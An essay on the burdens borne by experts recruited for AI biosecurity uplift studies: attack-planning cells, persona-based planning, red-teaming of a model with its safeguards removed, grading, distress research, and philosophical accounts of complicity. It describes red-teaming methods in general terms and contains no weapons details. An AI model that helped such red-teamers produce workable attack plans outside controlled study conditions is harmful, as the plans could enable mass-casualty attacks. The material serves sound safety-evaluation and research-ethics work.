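# Moral and reputational burdens on experts recruited to simulate weapons planning

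## What experts are asked to do in attack-planning studies

Companies that develop large AI models, and some government bodies, run studies to learn whether those models could help someone make or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Because nobody can test this by letting an attack go ahead, the studies rely on people who plan an attack on paper, question a model as an attacker would, or judge what others have written. Many of these people are biologists, chemists and security specialists, and some of them work on preventing such attacks. They may find the work unpleasant, fear that it helps the wrong side, or worry about what colleagues will think. These concerns influence who agrees to take part, and organisers have to decide how hard to press reluctant experts.

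### Why the studies need people

Developers want to measure uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a leading AI model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a harmful or dual-use task (one with both peaceful and hostile applications) with a model and without it. The group without the model usually has an internet search engine. Examining the model alone cannot show how much uplift it gives, because a model with extensive knowledge of virology may still give little if the search engine would have done as well or the user cannot put the knowledge to work.

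Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing their systems for dangerous biological capabilities, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to red-teaming and human uplift studies, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governments also do some of the testing. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, describe researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, assessing how OpenAI's GPT-4o helped people with standard tasks in biological research.

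Although the worry is mostly about amateurs, these studies need experts, partly because an amateur cannot tell a sound plan from a confident-sounding one. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, reviewers found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also wants to know whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit, and only people near that level can judge this. Automated tests help less than they did. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* raises the concern that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests, which leaves the decision to rest on softer human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the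 CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise finds that most of Anthropic's conclusion depends on red-teaming by people.

Human studies provide only indirect evidence of biological risk. An international working group convened by NTI, a security non-profit, and Concordia AI states that no current type of evaluation measures this risk directly (NTI, 2026). Experts who ask whether their work will show if a model is dangerous should be told that it will supply one piece of evidence.

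### Planners, and the RAND study

Experts may be invited to do any of four jobs. A planner writes all or part of an attack plan. A red-teamer questions a model as an adversary would. A task writer composes the problems that a model or a participant must solve, and a grader scores the results. Published studies also call planners "red teams", because red-teaming in its broad sense means testing any system by acting as an adversary would. An expert who agrees to "join a red team" may therefore have agreed to write a complete plan or to spend an afternoon questioning a chatbot, and should find out which.

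The best-known early study of planners is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which RAND, a US research institute, published in 2024. Researchers worked in cells of three and role-played hostile groups. Each of the four scenarios fixed the group's aims and resources, and the groups ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two cells had the internet plus one of two AI models. RAND added three cells with other mixes of experience to these twelve. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operation plan, and each member could work on it for at most 80 hours.

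Eight experts then scored every main plan, four of them for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two scores into a measure of viability by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The formula gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for logistics gets a 3 instead of a 5. The four main cells without a model averaged 3.52 and the eight with one averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" band begins.

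The study is out of date as a measure of AI because its models dated from summer 2023, but it still shows what the planner's job involves, which is weeks of sustained effort, in role, to produce a document that is supposed to work. One cell used the first page of its plan to contest the premise of its scenario, which is the closest thing to a protest in the study, although the cell may have objected to the scenario's plausibility and not to the exercise.

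Other organisers have asked planners for less. Walsh (2024), comparing OpenAI's 2024 study with RAND's, points out that OpenAI's participants worked alone to find key pieces of information and did not write a whole plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan only how to acquire a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that contractors wrote the plans and the consultancy Deloitte graded them. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures.

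Nobody can promise planners that their plans will be harmless just because earlier plans were poor. A newer model doesn't guarantee a good plan either. In a small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours and one of two recent models, and the median score was zero with both. Much also depends on the planner, because an expert has knowledge that a novice lacks.

### Red-teamers and task writers

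A red-teamer's work is more open-ended. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists starting questions that red-teamers are expected to help shape, such as how a model might affect the creation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some developers hire outside specialists for this work. For its Nova models, Amazon used Deloitte for biology, a university group for chemistry, and the firm Nemesys Insights for radiological and nuclear matters, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

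The immediate product is a set of transcripts with the expert's comments, but an expert guiding a strong model can come closer to a usable plan than a group of novices told to write one. In the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with it and then rated each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that a motivated expert could carry it out without significant changes. They judged the scenarios largely feasible. Science fellows on Anthropic's staff tried a similar exercise and produced plans that rated only marginally feasible. However, the specialists were rating work they had guided themselves, and nobody carried out any of the scenarios.

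Task writers mostly produce questions. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 1,010 prompts, derived earlier in their project from a map of the tasks an attacker would face. The set contains no answers, which they give as one reason it poses less of an information hazard, meaning a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A reader could learn from good questions what an attacker would need to know, but would still have to find the answers, which is the hard part.

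Writing a scoring guide brings an expert closer to planning an attack, because the guide has to describe what a correct step looks like. Writing a worked example brings them closer still. The Amazon study described below gave its participants a sample of a completed plan, which someone had to write. An expert who signs up to "develop materials" should ask whether the materials include such a sample.

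### Graders, and the Amazon study

RAND had researchers with relevant experience write the plans, but Amazon and Nemesys Insights gave that job to non-experts. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans and 67 experts grade them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled planners because they could already plan an attack without a model, which would muddle the measurement, and because safety frameworks concern whether a model newly enables people who could not plan an attack before.

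Each planner had to adopt the viewpoint of a persona, a fictional attacker. A profile of about a page described the attacker's life history, radicalisation and motives. For three of the four weapon types, the persona was a lone "incel", a man whose extremism stems from involuntary celibacy. Planners wrote in the first person and the future tense ("I will acquire..."), and facilitators checked at the end of the session that they had done so. The first session lasted six hours.

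One group planned without the model, then returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model's help. A second group never used the model, and a third had it from the start. This design made it possible to measure help in creating a plan separately from help in improving one. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met these criteria, and Amazon changed the model and retested it before wider release.

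Some graders were scientists, and others were specialists in terrorism, intelligence or law enforcement. Four to six of them scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The scientists rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Their instructions were to give a best estimate without supplying missing details or identifying which steps were wrong. The graders submitted only numbers, which are of no use to an attacker.

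RAND's graders met for two days, and the expert who gave each plan its lowest score opened the discussion by explaining that score. This procedure serves a good scientific purpose by bringing out misunderstandings, but explaining exactly why a plan fails is a step towards repairing it. An organiser can remove most of that step by asking only for scores, but will then learn less about why plans fail.

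The volume of reading is itself a burden on graders. The group sizes that Gupta and colleagues report imply about 700 plans. Each plan was read four times, so the average expert must have read more than forty plans for mass harm. The 15 experts who graded answers for Ackerman and colleagues had roughly 200 to 400 each, though these were replies to single questions, not whole plans.

### Three burdens that are easy to confuse

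When an expert declines one of these jobs as "distasteful", the word may cover any of three objections.

Discomfort is distress that the work causes, at the time or afterwards. People who test AI systems for other kinds of harm report it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites accounts of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers who knew they were talking to software. The accounts include moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong.

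Perceived complicity is the belief that contributing makes a person partly responsible for a wrong someone else commits, such as an attack by someone who obtains the plan. This is a judgement that a person can hold calmly, so a grader who is not distressed by the work may still think the study should not exist.

Professional stigma is a loss of standing that occurs when others associate the expert with something they condemn. It depends on what colleagues, employers or the public learn and how they react, so it can affect someone who enjoyed the work and sees nothing wrong with it.

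David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, seems to have had the first burden without the others. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an AI company hired Relman to test a model before release. One evening the chatbot described an attack in such detail that he had to take a walk to clear his head. Yet he told the story under his own name, sat for a photograph, and criticised the company's fixes as insufficient, so he probably did not fear for his reputation. Nothing in the account suggests that he felt he had done wrong.

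Another scientist in the same article had asked a chatbot for a dangerous laboratory protocol and spoke only anonymously, for fear of professional reprisal. The article does not describe the scientist as distressed. It is also unclear from the article whether the scientist feared reprisal for asking the question or for telling a reporter about the answer. A study organiser could do more about the first risk. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and other scientists worried that publicity about the risks could give attackers a road map. This comes closest to a worry about complicity, although it concerns publishing results rather than taking part in a study.

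These are newspaper anecdotes, and there is little other evidence about weapons experts. No study found so far measures their discomfort, perceived complicity or stigma. Research on AI testers in general is also limited. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical work on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Gupta and colleagues had 67 suitable experts read dozens of attack plans, but report no measure of how the experts felt about it.

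## Estimating how much distress the work will cause

Organisers need to estimate distress before they recruit anyone, so that they can decide what the invitation should warn people about and whether to change the task. They have no survey of planners or graders to consult, so they have to rely on a few first-hand accounts, some experiments on pretended harm, and research on people who test AI models for other kinds of harmful output.

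### Two first-hand accounts

In April 2026, The New York Times published David Relman's account of an evening in his home office when the chatbot he was testing began to answer questions he "hadn't thought to ask". He found its apparent cunning chilling. Relman has advised the US government on biological threats and already knew the subject, so his surprise seems to have come from the program's answers going beyond what he had considered. He could not tell the newspaper which model it was because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

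Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, described their own red-teaming in the Boston Globe in January 2024. Pendse and colleagues quote a passage in which the two expect to remember one dead face "for way too long" and write of "a deep emotional toll". Pendse and colleagues also cite the article as an example of red-teamers having to keep their discoveries confidential. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) repeats the article's motto for the job, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work". A tester who takes that motto seriously may start to wonder what their skill at the job implies about their character.

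Both accounts come from people who described their experience to a newspaper. Testers who felt nothing in particular rarely write articles about it, so the accounts are evidence that distress can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Why knowing it is pretence may not help

Everyone in an attack-planning study knows that no attack will follow. Whether this knowledge protects them from distress depends on why people dislike harming others. They may dislike it because they care about the victim's suffering, which psychologists call outcome aversion. If that is the only reason, a simulated attack should cause little distress, since it has no victim. But people may also have learned to find the act itself unpleasant because they associate it with suffering. This response, called action aversion, could arise even when a person knows that nobody will be hurt.

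In 2012, *Simulating Murder*, by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, tested the two ideas with 108 volunteers. One group performed five pretend attacks, such as firing a disabled handgun into an experimenter's face and smacking a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched someone else perform them. A third performed nonviolent actions that took similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife. Before each act, the experimenter told participants it was pretend and would cause no harm.

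The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow, as they tend to do under unpleasant stress:

total peripheral resistance = (mean arterial pressure ÷ cardiac output) × 80

In the minute before the act, resistance rose by an average of 75 among people about to perform a pretend attack, 34 among people about to watch one, and 29 among people about to do something harmless. The gap appeared before the first act, when nobody had yet done or seen anything. Aversion to the outcome alone can't easily explain this, because the outcome was the same whether a person acted or watched.

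However, the participants' own reports of their mood differed from the physiological results. Both performing and watching the attacks made people feel worse than the harmless actions did, and Cushman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. This suggests to an organiser that graders, who only read about attacks, are not exempt from distress, and that a mood questionnaire may miss part of what acting out harm does to people. The physiological results do rest on a reduced sample, because equipment faults and other problems removed 33 participants.

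Typing a plan is very different from swinging a hammer. Cushman and colleagues point out that an act may fail to trigger aversion if it doesn't look like harm, such as signing an order for torture. Writing a plan is closer to signing an order than to firing a gun. But a planner has to imagine the attack in some detail. Researchers who followed up this work argue in The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, that people judging a violent act imagine what it would be like to commit it and feel averse to the act as a result. According to Pacific Standard's *What's So Bad About Harm?*, they call this process "evaluative simulation". If they are right, a planner who writes in the first person as a persona (the fictional attacker of the Amazon study) may feel some of the same aversion. Their research concerned moral judgement, though, and nobody has tested the idea on planners.

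### What a text-only experiment can tell an organiser

Most attack-planning work happens in text, so it matters whether text alone can produce this kind of stress. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley et al., 2006) comes closest to testing this. In Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, and many continued to the maximum voltage. The 2006 study replaced the stranger with a crude computer-generated woman in virtual reality, and all 34 participants knew she was not real. They gave her a memory test and pressed a button to "shock" her after each of 20 wrong answers.

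Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman, who protested more and more and finally slumped forward. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start and then received her answers as text. The two groups behaved very differently:

| | Saw and heard her | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped or wanted to stop | 12 | 1 |
| Median wait before the next shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
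| Mean heart rate at rest, early in the test and late in the test | 70, 74 and 78 | 78, 82 and 79 |

The results of this experiment are weaker than Pendse and colleagues suggest when they cite it as evidence that even a text-only victim causes significant physiological stress. In the text group, skin conductance, a measure of general arousal, changed around the shocks, and heart rate rose at the start. But heart rate did not stay up, and the text group showed none of the heart-rate signs of stress around the shocks that the other group did. Its members also did not report significantly more bodily symptoms afterwards. With only 11 people, Slater and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

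The comparison also changed two things at once, because the woman was visible and protested in one condition, but communicated by text and never protested in the other. Slater and colleagues say they do not know what effect written protests would have had, so their experiment cannot show that text is safe. A modern chatbot, like the one Relman was using, can write fluently about victims and consequences, which the text in this experiment never did.

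Half of the 12 participants who wanted to stop gave every shock anyway, although they knew they were free to leave. The number of people who drop out of a study may therefore be well below the number who want to. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about a public red-teaming event. Its organisers called it safe because nobody had used the therapists on call, but people may have needed help and not asked for it.

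### What people who test AI models report

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, studied people whose jobs in AI and online services involve harmful content, including hate speech, child abuse and violent extremism. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 67 workers, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red-teamers. Most of the others moderated content or labelled data.

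Zhang and colleagues' most relevant finding for an attack-planning study is that the better a worker was at making a model produce harmful output, the worse that worker could feel about having done it. In most jobs, success partly makes up for unpleasant work. One red-teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors wrote, then bringing that language back to the team. Another was relieved to work from a prepared list of prompts, because they could think "I didn't come up with this". Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the red-teamers felt worse when they succeeded, and the group was so small that a percentage would mean little.

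Zhang and colleagues call some of what they found moral injury, meaning guilt or shame about what a person did or allowed rather than shock at a disturbing text. A planner might feel it over having written the attack, a grader over having read dozens of attacks and given high marks to the deadliest, and a red-teamer if the developer ignored a warning. The researchers relied on workers' own accounts and did not use a clinical test for moral injury, so their interviews cannot establish how common or lasting it is.

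Workers who spent more hours a week with harmful content tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Weekly hours were associated with about 13% of the variation in sleep and unbroken hours with about 18%, which leaves most of the variation to other causes. The correlations also do not prove that the hours caused the poor sleep. Average sleep was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The red-teamers worked with such content for a median of 15 hours a week, far less than most of the moderators.

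Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labor" and explain why it might be harder on people than moderation, even with shorter hours. A moderator decides what to do with material that already exists. A red-teamer helps make the material by playing a malicious person, working out what harm that person could do and getting the model to help, then records the result and begins again. Pendse and colleagues compare this with acting, where performers have reported nightmares about their characters' traumas and have confused a character's thoughts with their own. They also cite studies in which veterans who had killed showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

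Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy with other occupations and collected no new data from red-teamers. The comparison with veterans is the weakest, because those veterans had killed real people. The comparison with actors is closer, although an actor may spend months with a role and a planner may spend six hours with a persona. Cushman's experiment partly supports the theory, since performing pretend harm produced a stronger physical response than watching it, but not a larger effect on reported mood. An organiser has good reason to expect that planners and red-teamers will find the work more distressing than graders do, but the evidence does not settle this.

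### Why some testers enjoy the work

The best-known evidence against expecting much distress comes from an Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to make chatbots say harmful things, and report that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

However, they publish no figures for the attackers. The emotion ratings in their paper come from 15 other workers, who reviewed transcripts of the attacks and returned 49 survey responses. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), these reviewers averaged 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. Their work was closer to grading than to red-teaming, and their ratings are reassuring for graders. But a low average can include a few bad experiences. Four responses near the top of the scale would produce the 0.31 average for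 upset even if all the others were zero.

The attackers may well have been as cheerful as Ganguli and colleagues say. Their work differed from that of Zhang's red-teamers in several ways that could explain their cheerfulness.

The task was lighter than simulating weapons planning. Attackers chose their own topics and could avoid anything they would find upsetting, which a planner with an assigned weapon and persona cannot do. Conversations were short, typically one to four exchanges, and the attackers rated only about 35% of them as successful. If succeeding is part of what causes distress, frequent failure may have protected them. This is consistent with early trials in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), where 106 of 120 people who tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules said they had not met any harmful language, and nobody reported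 feeling worse than after similar tasks without harmful language.

Their exposure was probably lower too. About 50 people produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or about 620 conversations each over eight months. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so even these most active workers averaged at most 62 hours in total, or about two hours a week. Zhang's red-teamers worked a median of 15 hours a week.

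Selection probably also played a part. Crowdworkers who disliked the task could quit after five conversations, so most of the attacks came from people who had repeatedly chosen to continue. By contrast, most of the workers in Zhang's survey were full-time employees, and Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse red-teaming. Selection could also make Zhang's results overstate distress, because a voluntary study of well-being may attract workers who are already struggling.

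Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The amount of exposure and the freedom to leave seem the most likely explanations for the difference in lasting strain, but they do not explain why a single session was enough to shake Relman that evening. The content and the model's ability seem to matter more for that kind of shock. Anthropic's result is therefore a poor basis for telling weapons experts that they will enjoy the work, since they will usually be assigned a subject and use a much more capable model.

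Rates of reported distress vary widely between surveys of people who label harmful text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% of annotators said that the work had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language, and about half of these said "much more". In one of the tasks in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents*, only 13 of 209 raters (6%) gave such an answer to a similar question. Part of the gap may come from how the answers were counted. The 62% is based on each annotator's worst answer over repeated surveys, so one bad session was enough to put someone in that group. Nobody knows which of these groups weapons experts would resemble, so an organiser does not have the evidence to promise them that "few people find this upsetting".

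### Whether biosecurity experience protects people

Someone who has spent years thinking about biological attacks may find it unremarkable to imagine another. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT geneticist, has questioned chatbots about weapons since at least 2023. The New York Times reports that he sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, but more often plays a version of himself. Nothing in the article suggests that the work distresses him. Playing himself may help, because a scientist can ask about virology without having to think like a killer.

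But Relman had comparable experience and still had to leave his desk. Experience of a subject may not cover the part of the job that disturbs people. A virologist may know a pathogen thoroughly but never have considered how to choose victims. Experts also can't dismiss a frightening plan as nonsense as easily as novices can, because they may recognise that parts of it would work.

Familiarity with harmful content can also cause problems. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to it can cloud a person's judgement, and another felt both hardened and oversensitive. A grader who no longer reacts to the plans may be coping well or may have stopped paying proper attention, and the organiser cannot tell which from the grader's calm manner. People also differ in resilience, as Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, so asking each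 person how the work might affect them is better than judging by job title.

Professional testers can suffer for reasons that have little to do with any particular text. Several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, went on sick leave with stress, according to a 2026 Financial Times report that Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* summarises. The report attributes the stress to tight testing schedules and fear of what the new models can do. These were permanent staff with a continuing workload, so their experience is weak evidence about an expert who takes part for two days. It still suggests that an organiser should count a rushed timetable as a source of distress.

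The most useful question to ask a prospective participant is therefore about the task, such as "Have you ever written an attack plan from the attacker's point of view, and how did you feel that week?" Recruiters will learn more from the answer than from how long the person has worked in biosecurity.

### A rating sheet

The sheet below turns this evidence into six ratings, each from 0 to 2, that an organiser can make before recruiting. Nobody has validated it, and the scores are meant for comparing designs, not measuring harm. Some factors have better evidence than others. The rating for hours is based on correlations, mostly from studies of moderators. The ratings for persona and realism are based on experiments with pretended harm, and the rating for success on a handful of interviews. The isolation rating is based on research cited by Pendse and colleagues, in which moderators who talked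 to coworkers were less distressed. Secrecy has the least support, with only first-hand accounts and the reasonable guess that people cope worse with something they cannot mention.

Two hypothetical studies show how the sheet works. In Study A, eight microbiologists grade 40 plans each. Novices wrote the plans in the first person, as a persona, and most of the plans are poor. The graders work at home in short sessions, about six hours a week for four weeks, and submit only scores. They have no contact with one another, and they are allowed to say that they took part but not what they did.

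In Study B, six virologists spend two days in an office with a model without its usual safeguards. They work in pairs, play members of a violent group, and try to get the most workable plan they can. They may talk freely with the other pairs and describe the work to friends and colleagues in general terms.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | No attacker's viewpoint | Reads an attacker's words | Writes or speaks as the attacker | 1 | 2 |
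| Realism | Abstract or plainly fictional | Real subject, but mostly unworkable plans | Plans that an expert may think would work | 1 | 2 |
| Success at the task | Good work makes no plan more dangerous | Good work may improve part of a plan | Good work means the most dangerous plan possible | 0 | 2 |
| Hours | Two days or less in total | Several weeks, in sessions under two hours | Several weeks, in longer sessions | 1 | 0 |
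| Isolation | Works with others on the same task | Works alone, with regular contact | Works alone, with no contact | 2 | 0 |
| Secrecy | May describe the work in general terms | May say only that they took part | May not say that they took part | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 6 |

The totals are equal, but the two studies are likely to upset people in different ways. Study B scores 2 on persona, realism and success, so its organiser should expect that someone may have an evening like Relman's, despite the short duration, and should say so in the invitation. In Study A a sudden shock is less likely, and the greater danger is that a grader becomes tired, numb or unhappy over several weeks without anyone noticing. Study A's organiser could lower the score most easily by putting the graders in touch with one another. Study B's organiser could do so by dropping the persona, if the research question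 allows it.

Someone who has tried the task for a few hours should fill in the sheet, because an organiser who has only designed the task may misjudge how it feels. In a pilot for Slater's experiment, one of three people saw discomfort in the virtual woman although nobody had programmed any. The ratings also need revising whenever the model or the material changes. If Study A's organiser replaced the novices' plans with plans written by experts using a strong model, the realism rating would rise from 1 to 2, and the organiser should tell the graders before they read the new plans.

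## Judging whether taking part makes an expert complicit

An expert who expects to cope with the work may still refuse it, believing that it would make them complicit. This belief can be mistaken, so the expert or a reviewer can test it by argument. They should first ask which wrong the expert has in mind, because an expert may be complicit in one but not another. The wrong may be a future attack by someone who obtains the study's material, or the conduct of the company that pays for the study and wants to release the model.

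### Two accounts of complicity

Most people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks this excuses too many people. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, illustrates this with the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes. Just as many people would have died if 999 planes had gone, so each airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. Kutz still holds the airmen accountable, because they intentionally took part in what the group did. In Levine's view, this doesn't make each of them guilty of homicide, but they do owe something that a person at home in Iowa does not, such as regret and self-scrutiny.

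Kutz's account therefore depends on what people intend to be part of. In one example from *Complicity* (Kutz 2000), a person helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. The designer's position is close to that of someone who tests AI models.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin care more about causes. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that people are complicit if they voluntarily and knowingly contribute to another's wrong, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge, so an expert who deliberately avoids asking where a plan will end up can still be complicit. In a 2017 summary with the same title, they add that a potential contribution is enough.

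In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin deliberately set a low threshold for complicity. According to a review of the book, they want people to notice early that they have "a case to answer". They do not think that everyone with such a case has acted wrongly. The book opens with a soldier who asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. Lepora and Goodin conclude that contributing to a wrong "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation".

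They also offer a formula for blame, which an online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted freely, knew they were contributing to an act, and knew that act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility and so bears no blame. Contribution depends on how essential a person's part was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of events, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person made the plan or followed someone else's.

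A planner who writes as a persona voices an attacker's purpose without sharing it, so the second half of the formula is zero. The first half may still be above zero, because a mass-casualty attack is so bad that even a small contribution to one could leave a planner with substantial blame. Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, but it shows which facts would change the answer.

The two accounts can reach different conclusions about attack-planning studies, so a reviewer who used only one would miss a problem that the other identifies. A planner has no intention of joining a stranger's attack, so Kutz's principle gives little reason to call the planner complicit in one. Lepora and Goodin would still ask whether the plan could help the attacker. The reverse can be true of complicity with the sponsor. A grader whose scores changed nothing has contributed little to the release of a dangerous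 model, but may have knowingly taken part in the company's project of releasing it.

### Five questions for a reviewer

The table turns both accounts into questions.

| Question | If the worry is a future attack | If the worry is the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a wrong? | An attack would plainly be wrong, but it may never happen | Is the sponsor building or releasing something that it should not? |
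| Does the work contribute to it? | Could anything the expert produces help an attacker who obtained it? | Will the sponsor use the result to justify a release? |
| How essential is the contribution? | Could the attacker find the same help elsewhere, and would other obstacles remain? | Would the sponsor release the model anyway? |
| What does the expert know and intend? | Does the expert know what the material will contain and who will hold it? | Does the expert know what would follow from a bad result, and mean to help the release or to test whether it is safe? |
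| Can it be undone? | Can the organiser destroy the material, and what will people remember? | Can the expert withdraw, or object in public? |

Lawyers as well as philosophers disagree about what intention complicity requires. Under Anglo-American criminal law, an accomplice must contribute to someone else's crime with a guilty state of mind. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, reports that some authorities require the accomplice to want the crime to succeed, while others think it enough to know that the help will enable it. An expert in an honest study doesn't want an attack and knows of no particular crime, so the usual legal idea of an accomplice fits badly. The real issue is whether the expert and the organiser are taking an unreasonable risk.

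Experts can't dismiss the risk of helping an attacker just because the attacker would act of his own free will. Bazargan-Forward compares a person who asks a friend to commit a murder, with a 60% chance that the friend will do it, and a person who builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. He argues that if the victim dies, both are liable on the same basis, because each culpably caused the death. Unlike them, an expert doesn't want anyone to die, but the attacker's free choice doesn't remove the expert's responsibility for being careless.

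### George, the reluctant chemist

The best-known philosophical case about such work comes from Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In it, a man named George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the work with more zeal.

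Williams aimed the case at utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences for everyone. Utilitarians seem bound to tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this left out the importance of George doing the research himself. People have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Williams argued that George loses his integrity if he must drop a conviction central to his life whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

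A consequentialist can reply that the people whom the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does, and that it is self-indulgent of him to put his own moral purity ahead of their lives. His unhappiness counts, but only as one harm among many. Some consequentialists would add that the world may be safer if chemists feel a settled revulsion at weapons work, even though this will lead a few of them to refuse jobs they ought to take. The consequentialist reply is strong if the older man's facts are right, but George has heard them only from the person trying to recruit him.

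The organiser of a defensive study may make the same argument to experts: "if you don't do this, somebody less careful will." Experts have a weaker moral objection to accepting than George does, because his research is meant to produce better weapons, whereas the study is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. But the argument for accepting is also weaker, because George can do good by working slowly, while a reluctant planner who works slowly produces a poor plan, which may make a dangerous model look safe. An organiser who uses this argument to wear down a reluctant expert may therefore end up with an unhappy participant and a misleading result.

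The organiser should also be able to say who the less careful replacement would be. If the study would instead go ahead with one fewer grader, refusing would only weaken the evidence slightly, so the expert's choice is much easier than George's.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Some young American physicists faced a real version of the problem in the 1960s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether a small country could design one without access to secret research. In 1964 it asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and knew almost nothing about bombs, to try. Robert Selden joined them in 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records.

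According to *How two students built an A-bomb* (Burkeman, 2003), the head of the laboratory offered Dobson "interesting" work but could not describe it until he had a security clearance, which he could get only by accepting the job. On Lepora and Goodin's account, he bore little or no responsibility at that stage because he could not know what he would be contributing to. He probably had a chance to refuse later, though he had already taken the post by then. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) records that the physicists "agreed" to work on the project.

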